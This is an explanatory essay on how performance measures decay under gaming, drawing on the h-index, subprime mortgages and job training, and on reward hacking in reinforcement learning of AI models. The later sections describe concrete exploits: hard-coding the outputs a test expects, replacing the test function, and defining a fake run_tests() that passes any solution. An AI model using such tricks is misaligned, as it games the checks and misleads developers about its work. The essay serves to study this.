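# How measures decay as people learn to game them, and how reward hacking appears late in AI training

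## Proxies, gaming and what "late" means

Much of what people want from schools, hospitals, police forces and companies is hard to measure directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score for learning or a count of solved crimes for good policing. Proxies tend to work well enough while little depends on them. Once pay, funding or jobs depend on the number, the people being measured look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways have little to do with the work. Gaming is raising a proxy without a matching gain in what it stands for.

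Something similar can happen when developers train AI models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader's score is also a proxy, so a model in training can earn reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In some training runs, an exploit is absent or very rare for a long time and then spreads until it dominates. This looks much like what happens to an exam or a hospital target over the years.

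### Campbell, Goodhart and the rats of Hanoi

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Donald Campbell wrote one of the standard descriptions of how measures decay in institutions. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on each pupil's test gains, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. In Chicago, people trusted the census but not the voting statistics, even though the census had few safeguards and the voting statistics had elaborate ones. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power,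 while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In economist Charles Goodhart's wording (2006), a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came after his original. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, trace it to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in higher education.

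The four authors, who come from neuroscience, economics and ecology, also argue more broadly that both laws describe one phenomenon, proxy failure, and that it is a risk in any system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting on a proxy. Their article opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead ones. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

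John and colleagues name two conditions that together create pressure toward this kind of failure. Scores on the proxy must have consequences for whoever or whatever produces them, and the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal, such as breeding rats. Anything that searches for high scores will eventually find these ways, and in practice they often seem to be easier than working toward the goal.

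The paper does not claim that failure is certain. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal by cause and effect that they cannot drift far from it, and sometimes an outside force disciplines whoever sets the target (a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt). The paper also acknowledges that its link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing. It argues that there is pressure toward failure but gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict how many years an exam will remain a useful measure or how many steps a training run has before trouble starts.

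In a commentary printed with the article, the ecologist Peter Nonacs objected that some of these failures are not failures if the goal is correctly identified. If a peahen's goal is healthy sons, the peacock's tail is a bad proxy, because a huge tail makes a male less healthy. But Nonacs argued that the evolutionary goal is many grandchildren, and sons with huge tails produce many grandchildren, so the proxy is accurate. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on which goal is chosen and that no single choice is correct. They still thought the question of failure worth asking, since a population of peafowl that never started competing over tails would waste less energy and do better on average.

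The reply seems right, but it means that anyone who calls a measure broken has to say what the measure was for. The Texarkana contractors took advantage of this by arguing that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test. People can argue about the purpose of a school for a long time, but disputes about a coding task are usually shorter because the developers wanted a program that works.

Gaming can happen in this account without anyone intending it. In one of their AI examples, John and colleagues treat the candidate strategies, rather than the whole model, as the things being selected. This is a useful way to look at training, as a small task can show.

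### Four attempts at one coding task

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates. The grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the function on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The model being trained is called the policy because, for this purpose, it is a set of probabilities over everything it might write.

Training then repeats one loop. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, sets it out line by line. The program draws a batch of tasks and has the policy make several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. The grader scores every rollout, and the program adjusts the policy to make rollouts that scored above the average for their task more likely and those that scored below it less likely. One pass through the loop is a training step, and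 the next step starts from the adjusted policy.

The comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024 that DeepSeek applied to its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group itself as the yardstick and gives each rollout an "advantage":

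advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage pushes the probability of that rollout up and a negative one pushes it down. With four attempts, and a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, the possible outcomes are these:

| Result of the four attempts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
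| 1 pass, 3 fail | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 pass, 2 fail | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 pass, 1 fails | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All pass | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |
| All fail | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the last two rows, all four scores are equal, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Some versions add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the group, and as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. One of four failed attempts may be nearly right and the other three nonsense, but all four get the same score. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results, a change that raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from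 42 to 50 points.

Suppose one of the four attempts cheats by returning the outputs that the tests expect without sorting anything. The formula uses only the reward, so the cheat counts as a pass. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that all answers the grader marks correct share one advantage, so the method doesn't favor any particular division of the policy's probability among them. If the three honest attempts fail, the cheat has an advantage of +1.73 and is the only attempt in the group that training encourages. If one honest attempt passes, it and the cheat each get +1.00. If all four pass, nothing changes, and the cheat isn't penalized. How quickly an exploit becomes more common therefore depends partly on how well honest attempts do at the same task.

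GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the policy. Under a common setting, there is no benefit to raising the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than a fifth in one update. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while the limit has no practical effect on a token already at 90%. This slows the rise of unusual choices, whether good or bad. Many versions also penalize drifting away from the original model, though the *DAPO* team dropped this penalty, arguing that a model has to drift far to learn long chains of reasoning.

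### When the score and the work part ways

Metric decay occurs when the link between a measure and the performance it is meant to show weakens over time. Gaming is one of several causes. A measure that was poor from the beginning has not decayed. John and colleagues make this distinction in their reply to the commentaries, using "open failure" for a proxy that is bad for reasons unrelated to its pursuit and "closed failure" for one that the pursuit itself makes worse. Relying more heavily on a crude measure may still help in an open failure, but it tends to worsen the problem in a closed one.

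Detecting a measure's decay requires a second measure that people have no reason to game, such as another test of the same subject that teachers don't prepare pupils for. In AI training, researchers use a gold evaluation, a stricter check of the real task that they keep out of the training loop. For the date-sorting function, it might be several hundred extra test cases or a programmer's review of the code.

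In training, the counterpart of metric decay is a proxy score that keeps rising while the gold evaluation stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the usual course. Early in training, high reward goes together with real quality. Later, strong optimization pushes the policy toward unusual outputs that the grader can't judge reliably, and superficial features can decide the score. One formal definition of reward hacking that the survey cites is stricter and requires true performance to drop. For most practical purposes a stall is bad enough, since the score is then rising without real improvement.

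Unit tests can be gamed too. *DAPO* uses a fixed rule to score final answers because learned reward models, which imitate human or AI judgments, are prone to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues accept that such checks are objective but call them narrow, because they reward the final result and ignore how the model got there. A suite of ten tests checks a function on only ten inputs, and the cheating attempt above passes all ten.

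Metric decay among schools or hospitals often concerns the correlation between scores and performance, whereas the curves from a training run show averages for a single policy. An average can inflate while the correlation holds. If every school drills its pupils to an extra ten points, the average score overstates what children know, but the ranking of the schools is as informative as before. John and colleagues allow for this case when they note that some proxies stay informative even while they inflate. A measure can therefore be useless for tracking progress over time and still be fine for telling good schools from bad ones.

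### Tried late, common late, noticed late

The claim that reward hacking appears late in training can mean that the policy first tried an exploit late, that the exploit became common late, or that somebody noticed it late. Readers often can't tell from a report which of these is meant, and they can't tell from a reward curve either.

An exploit is tried late if no rollout contains it until far into the run. This is hard to establish because training involves so many attempts. In its main experiments, *DAPO* sampled 16 responses to each of 512 tasks, or 8,192 rollouts per step. At that scale, an exploit that is possible on every task and has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given attempt would turn up about once every twelve steps. At one in 1,000, it would turn up about eight times in every step, and its rate would still look like a flat line at zero on a chart of the run. An exploit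 that seems absent early in a run may therefore only be too rare to see on the chart, and someone who wants to show that it was really new has to search the early rollouts for it.

An exploit becomes common late if its hack rate, the share of rollouts that exploit the loophole, stays low until late in training. Researchers usually mark the onset of hacking at the first step where this rate passes some threshold, but they don't all use the same threshold. If a run's hack rate passes 1% at step 50 and 50% at step 400, the same run has an early onset with a 1% threshold and a late onset with a 50% threshold.

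When people notice an exploit depends on when they check for it. A successful cheat raises the reward curve as much as an honest success, so researchers can't detect cheating from the curve alone. If they run the gold evaluation only once, at the end, every exploit in the run will seem to have arrived late. Institutions have the same problem over longer periods. In Texarkana, it took an outside evaluator to discover what the contractors were doing. A trick that a few teachers use in the first year might be routine by the fourth and be uncovered by an audit only in the eighth, and a newspaper reader would reasonably conclude that the cheating was recent.

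The difference matters when deciding when to stop a training run. Stopping early can avoid an exploit that becomes common late, but not one that was common from the first steps and that nobody had checked for.

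## How an institutional measure loses its meaning

A measure helps people judge schools, hospitals or lenders only if the good ones score better than the bad ones. In 1994, the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that performance measures tend to become worse at distinguishing good performers from bad as people use them, and named four processes that cause this, one of which is cheating. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) applied the argument to government agencies. The paradox is a weak correlation between an organization's performance indicators and its performance, which they think develops because indicators become less informative over time.

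### Four ways to run down

In positive learning, people get better at what the measure records until nearly all of them do it well. If almost every restaurant in a city passes its hygiene inspection, the certificate in the window no longer helps anyone choose where to eat, even though the kitchens have become cleaner. Selection has a similar result. Poor performers close or lose their jobs, better ones replace them, and those who remain are too alike for the measure to distinguish.

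Suppression means that people ignore real differences in performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw say the least about this process. An example would be an office that rates all its staff "satisfactory" in every annual review, even though their performance differs.

Perverse learning, or gaming, happens when people find out which parts of their work count toward the measure and use that knowledge to raise their scores. Van Thiel and Leeuw take an example from a 1995 article by Peter Smith on Britain's National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation. The average recorded wait fell, but the clock started only after a patient's first hospital consultation. Hospitals were postponing these consultations, so patients waited as long as before, but less of their wait was counted.

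Hospitals could do this without falsifying any records. Each reported wait could be correct by the official definition, so an audit that only compared the reports with the hospitals' files would have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, someone had to look at the time before the consultation, which the target left out.

The Dutch police had the opposite problem. Their clearance rate, the percentage of crimes they solved, was falling, so they seemed to be getting worse at their job. Yet over the same period they arrested more offenders, and more were prosecuted and punished. In a 1999 study that van Thiel and Leeuw describe, Wiebrens and Essers traced the falling rate to changes in crime itself. Crime had become more violent, but the clearance rate gave a serious offense no more weight than a minor one. The police were also catching more groups who had committed a crime together, such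 as vandals. Arresting five teenagers for smashing one bus shelter adds five arrests but only one solved crime.

Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator was performing badly, not the police, and that the authorities should replace it. More arrests don't prove better policing, since there may have been more offenders to arrest. But the case shows how a measure can go wrong without gaming, and it doesn't fit any of the four processes. The police didn't learn to exploit the rate, and they didn't become so good that the rate could no longer distinguish between them. The rate fell because the crimes changed while the formula stayed the same. A ministry that cut police budgets in response would have punished officers for a fall they hadn't caused.

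### What gaming does to a correlation

A small calculation shows how these processes differ. Suppose that a hospital's score is the sum of three parts:

measure = performance + noise + gaming

Performance is what patients care about. Noise is luck, such as an unusually healthy group of patients. Gaming is whatever the hospital adds to its score without doing better work. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that knowing how much a hospital games, for instance, tells you nothing about how good it is. Their variances, which describe how widely hospitals are spread on each part, then simply add up, and the correlation between the measure and performance is:

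correlation = √(variance of performance / variance of measure)

If performance has a variance of 1, noise 0.25 and gaming 0, the measure has a variance of 1.25 and a correlation with performance of √(1/1.25), or 0.89. The table shows what happens to this fairly good measure in several situations.

| Situation | Variance of performance | Variance of noise | Variance of gaming | Variance of measure | Correlation with performance |
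|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Everyone games by the same amount | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Some game much more than others | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| Everyone improves and the weak catch up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The weak fake half of the gap | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

When everyone games a measure equally, its correlation with what it is meant to measure doesn't change. If every school drills its pupils to an extra ten points, the scores still rank the schools as accurately as before. Average school test scores and official fuel-consumption figures for cars have both drifted away from actual learning and fuel use, but we can't tell from the drift alone whether the rankings also became less accurate.

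When some hospitals game the measure more than others, the ranking becomes less accurate. With a gaming variance of 1, hospitals differ as much in how much they game as in how well they treat patients, and the correlation drops to 0.67.

Real improvement can lower the correlation almost as much as gaming. If every hospital gets better and the weak ones catch up until the variance of performance is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.71. The noise hasn't changed, so the measure describes each hospital as accurately as before, but the hospitals differ less and luck now accounts for half of the variance in the scores. Selection also lowers the correlation. If performance follows a bell curve and the worse half of the hospitals closes, the correlation among the rest is about 0.77.

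The last row drops the assumption of independence. Each hospital fakes enough to close half of the gap between its own performance and the best hospital's, so the weakest fake the most. The scores have the same variance and the same correlation with performance as in the row above. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the weak hospitals caught up or learned to fake half of the difference. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, observes that when people improve what is measured, with or without improving the underlying performance, the differences in measured performance usually shrink. The last two rows show this shrinkage, first with real improvement and then without it.

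A weakening correlation is therefore a reason to look for gaming, but not proof of it. Each of the following studies reports a weakening correlation between a measure and a better measure of the same thing, and each had to address explanations other than gaming.

### The h-index and the thousand-author paper

A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. A scientist with an h-index of 30, for example, has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, and it now affects hiring, promotion and funding.

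In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared the h-index with scientific awards. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers they could find in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and collected their publications and citations year by year from 1970. They also counted awards and honors such as Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and membership in national academies. About three quarters of the 4,000 researchers had none.

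For each year, the two authors ranked researchers by h-index and by awards, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their main statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings agree about every pair of people, and 0 if agreements and disagreements cancel out. Among the physicists, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then dropped to 0.00 by 2019. Averaged over all four fields and two citation databases, tau fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead.

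Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. For the highly cited physicists, the average number of coauthors per paper was 121 in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large research consortia list all their members as authors on every paper, and the h-index gives each of them full credit for every citation. Koltun and Hafner therefore also tested h-frac, a version that divides a paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. A paper with 600 citations and 3,000 authors then gives each author a fifth of a citation. The average tau for h-frac didn't decline; it was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019.

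This comparison rules out the explanation that prize committees simply became more arbitrary, because h-frac should then have lost its link with awards too. Koltun and Hafner's findings held when they gave rare awards ten times the weight, ignored how many awards a person had, or used random subsets of the awards. The findings also held for the less cited half of the researchers, and for separate groups whose most productive years fell in the 2000s and the 2010s.

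The most informative check excluded researchers who averaged more than 100 coauthors per paper. The h-index still declined strongly among the rest, so the giant consortia are only an extreme case of a broader change in authorship.

The data can't separate scientists who gamed the index from those who didn't. Someone who spends ten years building part of a particle detector may sign hundreds of papers because that is the consortium's rule, without thinking about the h-index. Others may well have added colleagues' names to papers as a favor and expected the same in return. In 1981, long before the h-index, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned that giving every author full credit let people earn "false brownie points." He wanted the credit divided among the authors, much as h-frac divides it.

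Koltun and Hafner chose their researchers by total citations, which large author lists also inflate, so the physics sample probably contains more consortium members than a list drawn up by reputation would. A tau of zero among these highly cited researchers doesn't mean that the h-index can't tell a leading physicist from an average one. The h-frac stayed correlated with awards while hardly any committee used it and researchers had little reason to raise it, so its past stability is weak evidence of how it would hold up if careers depended on it.

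### Mortgage scores after lenders began selling the loans

The pressure on the measure is easier to trace in the American subprime mortgage market, which served borrowers with poor credit. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to learn about the borrower. Some of what it can learn is hard information, which anyone can check later. The main examples are the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. The rest is soft information, which is difficult to document, such as a hunch that the borrower will soon lose their job or that an appraiser has overvalued the house.

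Around 2000, lenders began to sell many more of their subprime loans to investors, a practice called securitization. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that this removed lenders' reason to collect soft information, which investors can't verify. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, but the lender discovers that one is likely to default. Investors will pay the same price for either loan, so the lender can make and sell both, and soon has no reason to investigate applicants.

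This can happen even when investors aren't fooled. In the theoretical model in Rajan, Seru and Vig's 2009 draft of the paper, investors understand exactly what lenders are doing and pay less for the loans, but the quality of the loans behind a given credit score still falls.

The draft tests this on securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. If lenders had stopped using soft information, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios should have explained more and more of the variation in interest rates. They explained about 3% of it in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006.

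Rajan and colleagues then built a statistical model of default from loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. They applied it to loans issued between 2001 and 2006, when lenders securitized about 70%. The model predicted too few defaults for every later year, and the errors grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, which was 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. For 2006 loans, the gap was 25.5 points.

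The model also became worse at telling risky loans from safe ones. By one measure of fit, its predictions explained about 3% of the variation in actual defaults among 2001 loans and about 1% among 2006 loans.

The obvious rival explanation is the fall in house prices, which led many borrowers to default when they might otherwise have sold or refinanced. It can't explain the errors for loans issued up to 2004, because the national price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. For later loans, the authors re-estimated the model each year on all the data up to that point, then added the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. This gave the model information that no forecaster could have had when the loan was issued.

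| Average underprediction of defaults, in percentage points | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model built on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model re-estimated each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Re-estimated, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

House prices thus account for a good part of the remaining error, more than half of it for 2006 loans, but not all of it.

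To check whether the model was just bad at forecasting, Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They built models from the earliest low-documentation loans and used them to predict defaults on similar loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off. The average error was close to zero.

Interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score moved closer together, and did so about three times as fast for borrowers with low scores as for those with higher ones. This counts against another possible explanation, that selling loans gave lenders cheaper funding and so let them lend to riskier borrowers at a profit. In that case, lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more, and rates among people with the same score should have spread out.

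The researchers also looked for gaming by borrowers. Someone who temporarily raises their credit score to get a loan should see it drop soon afterward. If gaming explained the model's errors, these drops should have been most common among borrowers with low scores, where the model did worst, but they were more common among borrowers with high scores.

The study's weak point is that soft information can't be observed in the data, so its loss has to be inferred from other evidence. The study also argues that if borrowers did manipulate their scores, a careful lender could have noticed, and that failing to notice would itself be a loss of soft information. By this reasoning, almost any hidden worsening of the loans could count in favor of the hypothesis. Securitization also rose steadily while the market was changing in many other ways, and the study has no comparison group of lenders kept out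 of securitization by chance. Still, the errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation, and a general decline in the economy would not obviously produce that pattern.

In this account, the measure decayed because lenders dropped the part of their job that investors couldn't see, which makes it a case of perverse learning. They didn't need to falsify anything. Rajan and colleagues call it an instance of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship estimated under one set of incentives may not hold when those incentives change. The critique is closely related to Goodhart's law.

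### Watching a measure begin to count

People usually hide gaming, so researchers rarely observe it directly. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes looking for its effect when a measure is introduced. If people can raise a measure without doing the intended work, its association with the organization's true goal should weaken once rewards depend on it. A measure that was always poor will have a weak association both before and after, so the comparison distinguishes it from one that incentives have made worse.

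*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes the incentives for agencies that ran job training under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal program for people who had trouble finding work. Training centers that met their targets typically received extra money. The targets measured outcomes that were fairly easy to record, such as whether trainees had jobs and what they earned. But the public was paying for value added, meaning how much better trainees did than they would have done without the program.

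A training center that enrolls people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming, will have excellent employment figures but add almost nothing. A center that helps someone with very poor prospects into a badly paid job may add a great deal and still miss its target. Most of the standards made this problem worse because they rewarded the level trainees reached rather than their gains.

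The job training program was a good place for the test because its new performance measures arrived through a natural experiment, a change that resembles an experiment although nobody designed it as one. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with distortion, as the measures tracked the true goal less well after they were introduced. But Sloof and van Praag (2014), who borrowed the method for *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe this evidence as weak.

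The test assumes that the association changed only because of people's choices about where to put their effort. Sloof and van Praag think this probably held in the job-training case. The hospital calculation gives a reason to check also whether the agencies' real performance became more alike over the same period, since this would lower the correlation too.

Courty and Marschke use another criterion to tell harmful gaming from effort that is merely badly divided between useful tasks. The criterion is the covariance of the measure and the true goal, which is the correlation before dividing by how spread out each of them is. In the hospital example, the covariance is 1 without gaming, and it stays at 1 if the gaming is unrelated to real performance. If gaming instead takes staff away from patients, so that each faked point lowers real performance by half a point, a gaming variance of 1 reduces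 the covariance to 0.75. In Courty and Marschke's model, a fall in the covariance is a sign of gaming, provided that incentives as a whole haven't become weaker.

Other research on the same program found more direct evidence of gaming. Marschke and Courty, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied agencies that timed and reported outcomes strategically to get larger awards. They found that this harmed the program's true goal, rather than only changing the reported figures. Courty and Marschke's *Making Government Accountable* (2003) describes the program's history as a repeating cycle in which the federal agency sets measures, local managers learn to game them, and the agency finds out and revises them.

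However, some of the program's measures were poor from the start. Heckman and colleagues report that short-term outcomes don't necessarily correlate strongly with the value training adds. A measure like that can't lose much meaning when managers begin to game it, which may be one reason the before-and-after test gave only weak results.

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to executive pay. In the 1990s, many American companies began to base their executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, roughly a company's profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. The measure was attractive because it seemed to follow the company's value closely. They used the return to shareholders as their measure of value, and asked whether Economic Value Added still followed it closely once bonuses depended on Economic Value Added.

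Companies choose how to pay their executives, so this was not a natural experiment. A board might adopt the measure just after a few years in which, by chance, it tracked the company's value unusually well. The association would then usually weaken even if nobody gamed the measure. Sloof and van Praag therefore matched each adopting company with similar companies that didn't adopt the measure, and compared the changes in the two groups. They chose one set of matches by size and industry, to account for changes in the economy, and another to account for the possibility that the association was unusually strong before adoption.

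They concluded that the measure is distorted and that executives can game it. The consulting firm that owns the official formula makes adjustments that outsiders can't fully see, so they used a simplified version calculated from published accounts. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. They warned against dropping the measure because of this result. Every realistic alternative can probably be gamed too, and this one may be less distorted than most.

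### What makes a measure decay faster

The best evidence concerns the pressure to game a measure. The job-training and executive-pay studies each compare a measure before and after it began to affect rewards. Both find that it tracked the goal less well afterward, though the job-training result is weak. In the mortgage market, the default model's errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans, as would be expected if pressure were the cause, but the data come from a single market in which the pressure only increased.

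In a 1997 survey that van Thiel and Leeuw cite, 104 heads of British primary schools described problems with performance indicators in their own words. Together they mentioned nearly every side effect on a standard list, including tunnel vision, the neglect of whatever isn't measured. The survey shows that heads recognized these problems, but it can't show that more pressure on them would have produced more problems.

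Heckman and colleagues report that officials in the job-training system wanted to demonstrate continuous improvement, and that this probably gave centers a reason to show lower performance early on, to leave room to rise later. A manager who beats this year's target by a wide margin may gain only a harder target for next year.

Van Thiel and Leeuw also argue that indicators decay faster when there are few of them, especially if they cover only part of the work and never change. This makes sense, because it is easier to neglect unmeasured work when most work is unmeasured. Their evidence is mainly that public agencies' annual reports lack measures of quality and productivity, which shows that indicators are scarce but not whether scarce indicators decay faster.

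The mortgage study offers better support, although it addressed a different question. Lenders reported the borrower's job, income and assets for loans with full documentation, but much less for loans with low documentation. The default model's errors were about equal for both kinds of loan in 2001 and 2002, but from 2003 onward they were substantially larger for low-documentation loans. The two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same neighborhoods, so local house prices and unemployment are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the borrowers may have differed in other ways, since people who can't or won't document their income are not a random group.

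Van Thiel and Leeuw think too much measurement can be as harmful as too little, because an organization with many indicators to satisfy may end up working mainly for the people who check them. They repeat Meyer and Gupta's recommendation to use several uncorrelated indicators that vary over time. None of the studies here tested that advice.

The evidence that vague goals cause measures to lose their meaning consists almost entirely of examples. Employment agencies are supposed to help the people who most need help, but governments judge them by how many people they place in jobs, and the quickest way to place many people is to take on the ones who need little help. Some Belgian welfare services began to choose easy clients over difficult ones, a practice called cream skimming. These examples are plausible, but nobody in this literature compared agencies with vague goals to similar agencies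 with clear ones. Other factors also affect who ends up in a program. Heckman and colleagues found that cream skimming was important in the job-training program they studied, but so were the eligibility rules, whether people had heard of the program and whether they wanted to join.

The mortgage case suggests that a clear goal gives a measure little protection. Investors clearly wanted borrowers to repay their loans, but the measure still decayed within a few years. The case also weakens another of van Thiel and Leeuw's suggestions, that public agencies are especially prone to the problem because they can't go bankrupt and often have no competitors. Subprime lenders were private companies that could go bankrupt. As with the hospitals, someone else relied on the lenders' number and couldn't easily see the rest of their work.

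Van Thiel and Leeuw close by asking researchers to formulate and test theories of why performance paradoxes occur. Much remained untested when they wrote, and the later studies give no general rate of decay. The physicists' h-index held up for twenty years and then collapsed in nine, but this doesn't show that a measure can resist pressure for twenty years. Hirsch didn't propose the h-index until 2005, so nobody could have been aiming at it for most of those twenty years.

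## How exploration finds a loophole during training

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy tries. If no rollout contains an exploit, training can't make that exploit more common, even if the grader would have accepted it every time. A loophole can therefore stay open for an entire run without affecting training.

### The chance of a first hit

Suppose each rollout has the same small probability p of containing the exploit. One rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

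1 − (1 − p)^n

If each rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an exploit, a 100-step run with 256 rollouts per step (25,600 in total) has a 92% chance of hitting it at least once. With 64 rollouts per step (6,400 in total), the chance is 47%.

| Probability of the exploit in one rollout | Chance of a hit in 100 steps, 64 rollouts a step | Chance of a hit in 100 steps, 256 rollouts a step |
|---|---|---|
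| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

An exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many rollouts to find. This is probably one reason why more rollouts per task can make hacking appear earlier, as Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack*. The formula treats p as fixed, which is only roughly right, because training on honest attempts changes the policy and can make an exploit more or less likely before it first occurs.

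The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and in GRPO they nearly are, because the policy keeps no record of which attempts failed. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a game in which a model has to enter a passcode of three colors. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model got it right 60% of the time before training, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, the success rate stayed at zero, even with groups of 256 attempts. If those three colors are the only ones in the game, there are just 27 possible codes. Random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 256 tries, and guessing without repeating failed codes would take at most 27.

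As in the date-sorting example, the model learns an exploit only if the attempt that finds it scores above the average of its group. An exploit can easily do so on problems that are too hard for the model, because the honest attempts all fail. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls the lack of progress on such problems "exploration stagnation", which an exploit can end.

On easy problems, the model often learns nothing from a first exploit because the honest attempts pass too. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates how often a group contains both passes and failures. With eight rollouts, this happens 83% of the time if each has a 20% or 80% chance of passing, but only 57% of the time if the chance is 10% or 90%. The same arithmetic applies to a first exploit. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the other seven rollouts in its group will all pass in 48% of cases, and the exploit then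 has no advantage over them. Counting only exploits that have an advantage, the 92% chance above drops to 74%. On problems that the model nearly always fails, almost every exploit has an advantage.

### What sets the starting probability

A model's initial chance of trying an exploit comes partly from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model that has read about programmers tricking test suites has some idea of how to do it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether reading about reward hacking makes a model more likely to do it. They generated two sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards and the other describing a world in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward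 hacking. They continued pretraining a small Claude model on one set or the other, then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers.

One test used simple Python problems. The prompt included the grading code, with comments describing a flaw that let a solution replace the test function. The model that had read about a hacking Claude tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its answers, or about one in 1,100. The rate was 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for a model that had read neither set of documents, and 0.01% for one that had read about an honest Claude.

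Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and they used about 150 million tokens of pro-hacking text, far more than a model would normally be trained on. More realistic training afterward reduced the attempts to zero or nearly zero. In a separate experiment, a later stage of training also left very little reward-seeking behavior. But when the researchers then put the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, those trained on the pro-hacking documents became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. A model that rarely seeks reward before reinforcement learning may therefore still be affected by its earlier training.

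The prompt can also raise p. In one of the two loopholes that Deng and colleagues studied, the prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model can exploit this by defining its own run_tests() that passes any solution. If the name weren't in the prompt, the model would have to guess it, and p would be much lower.

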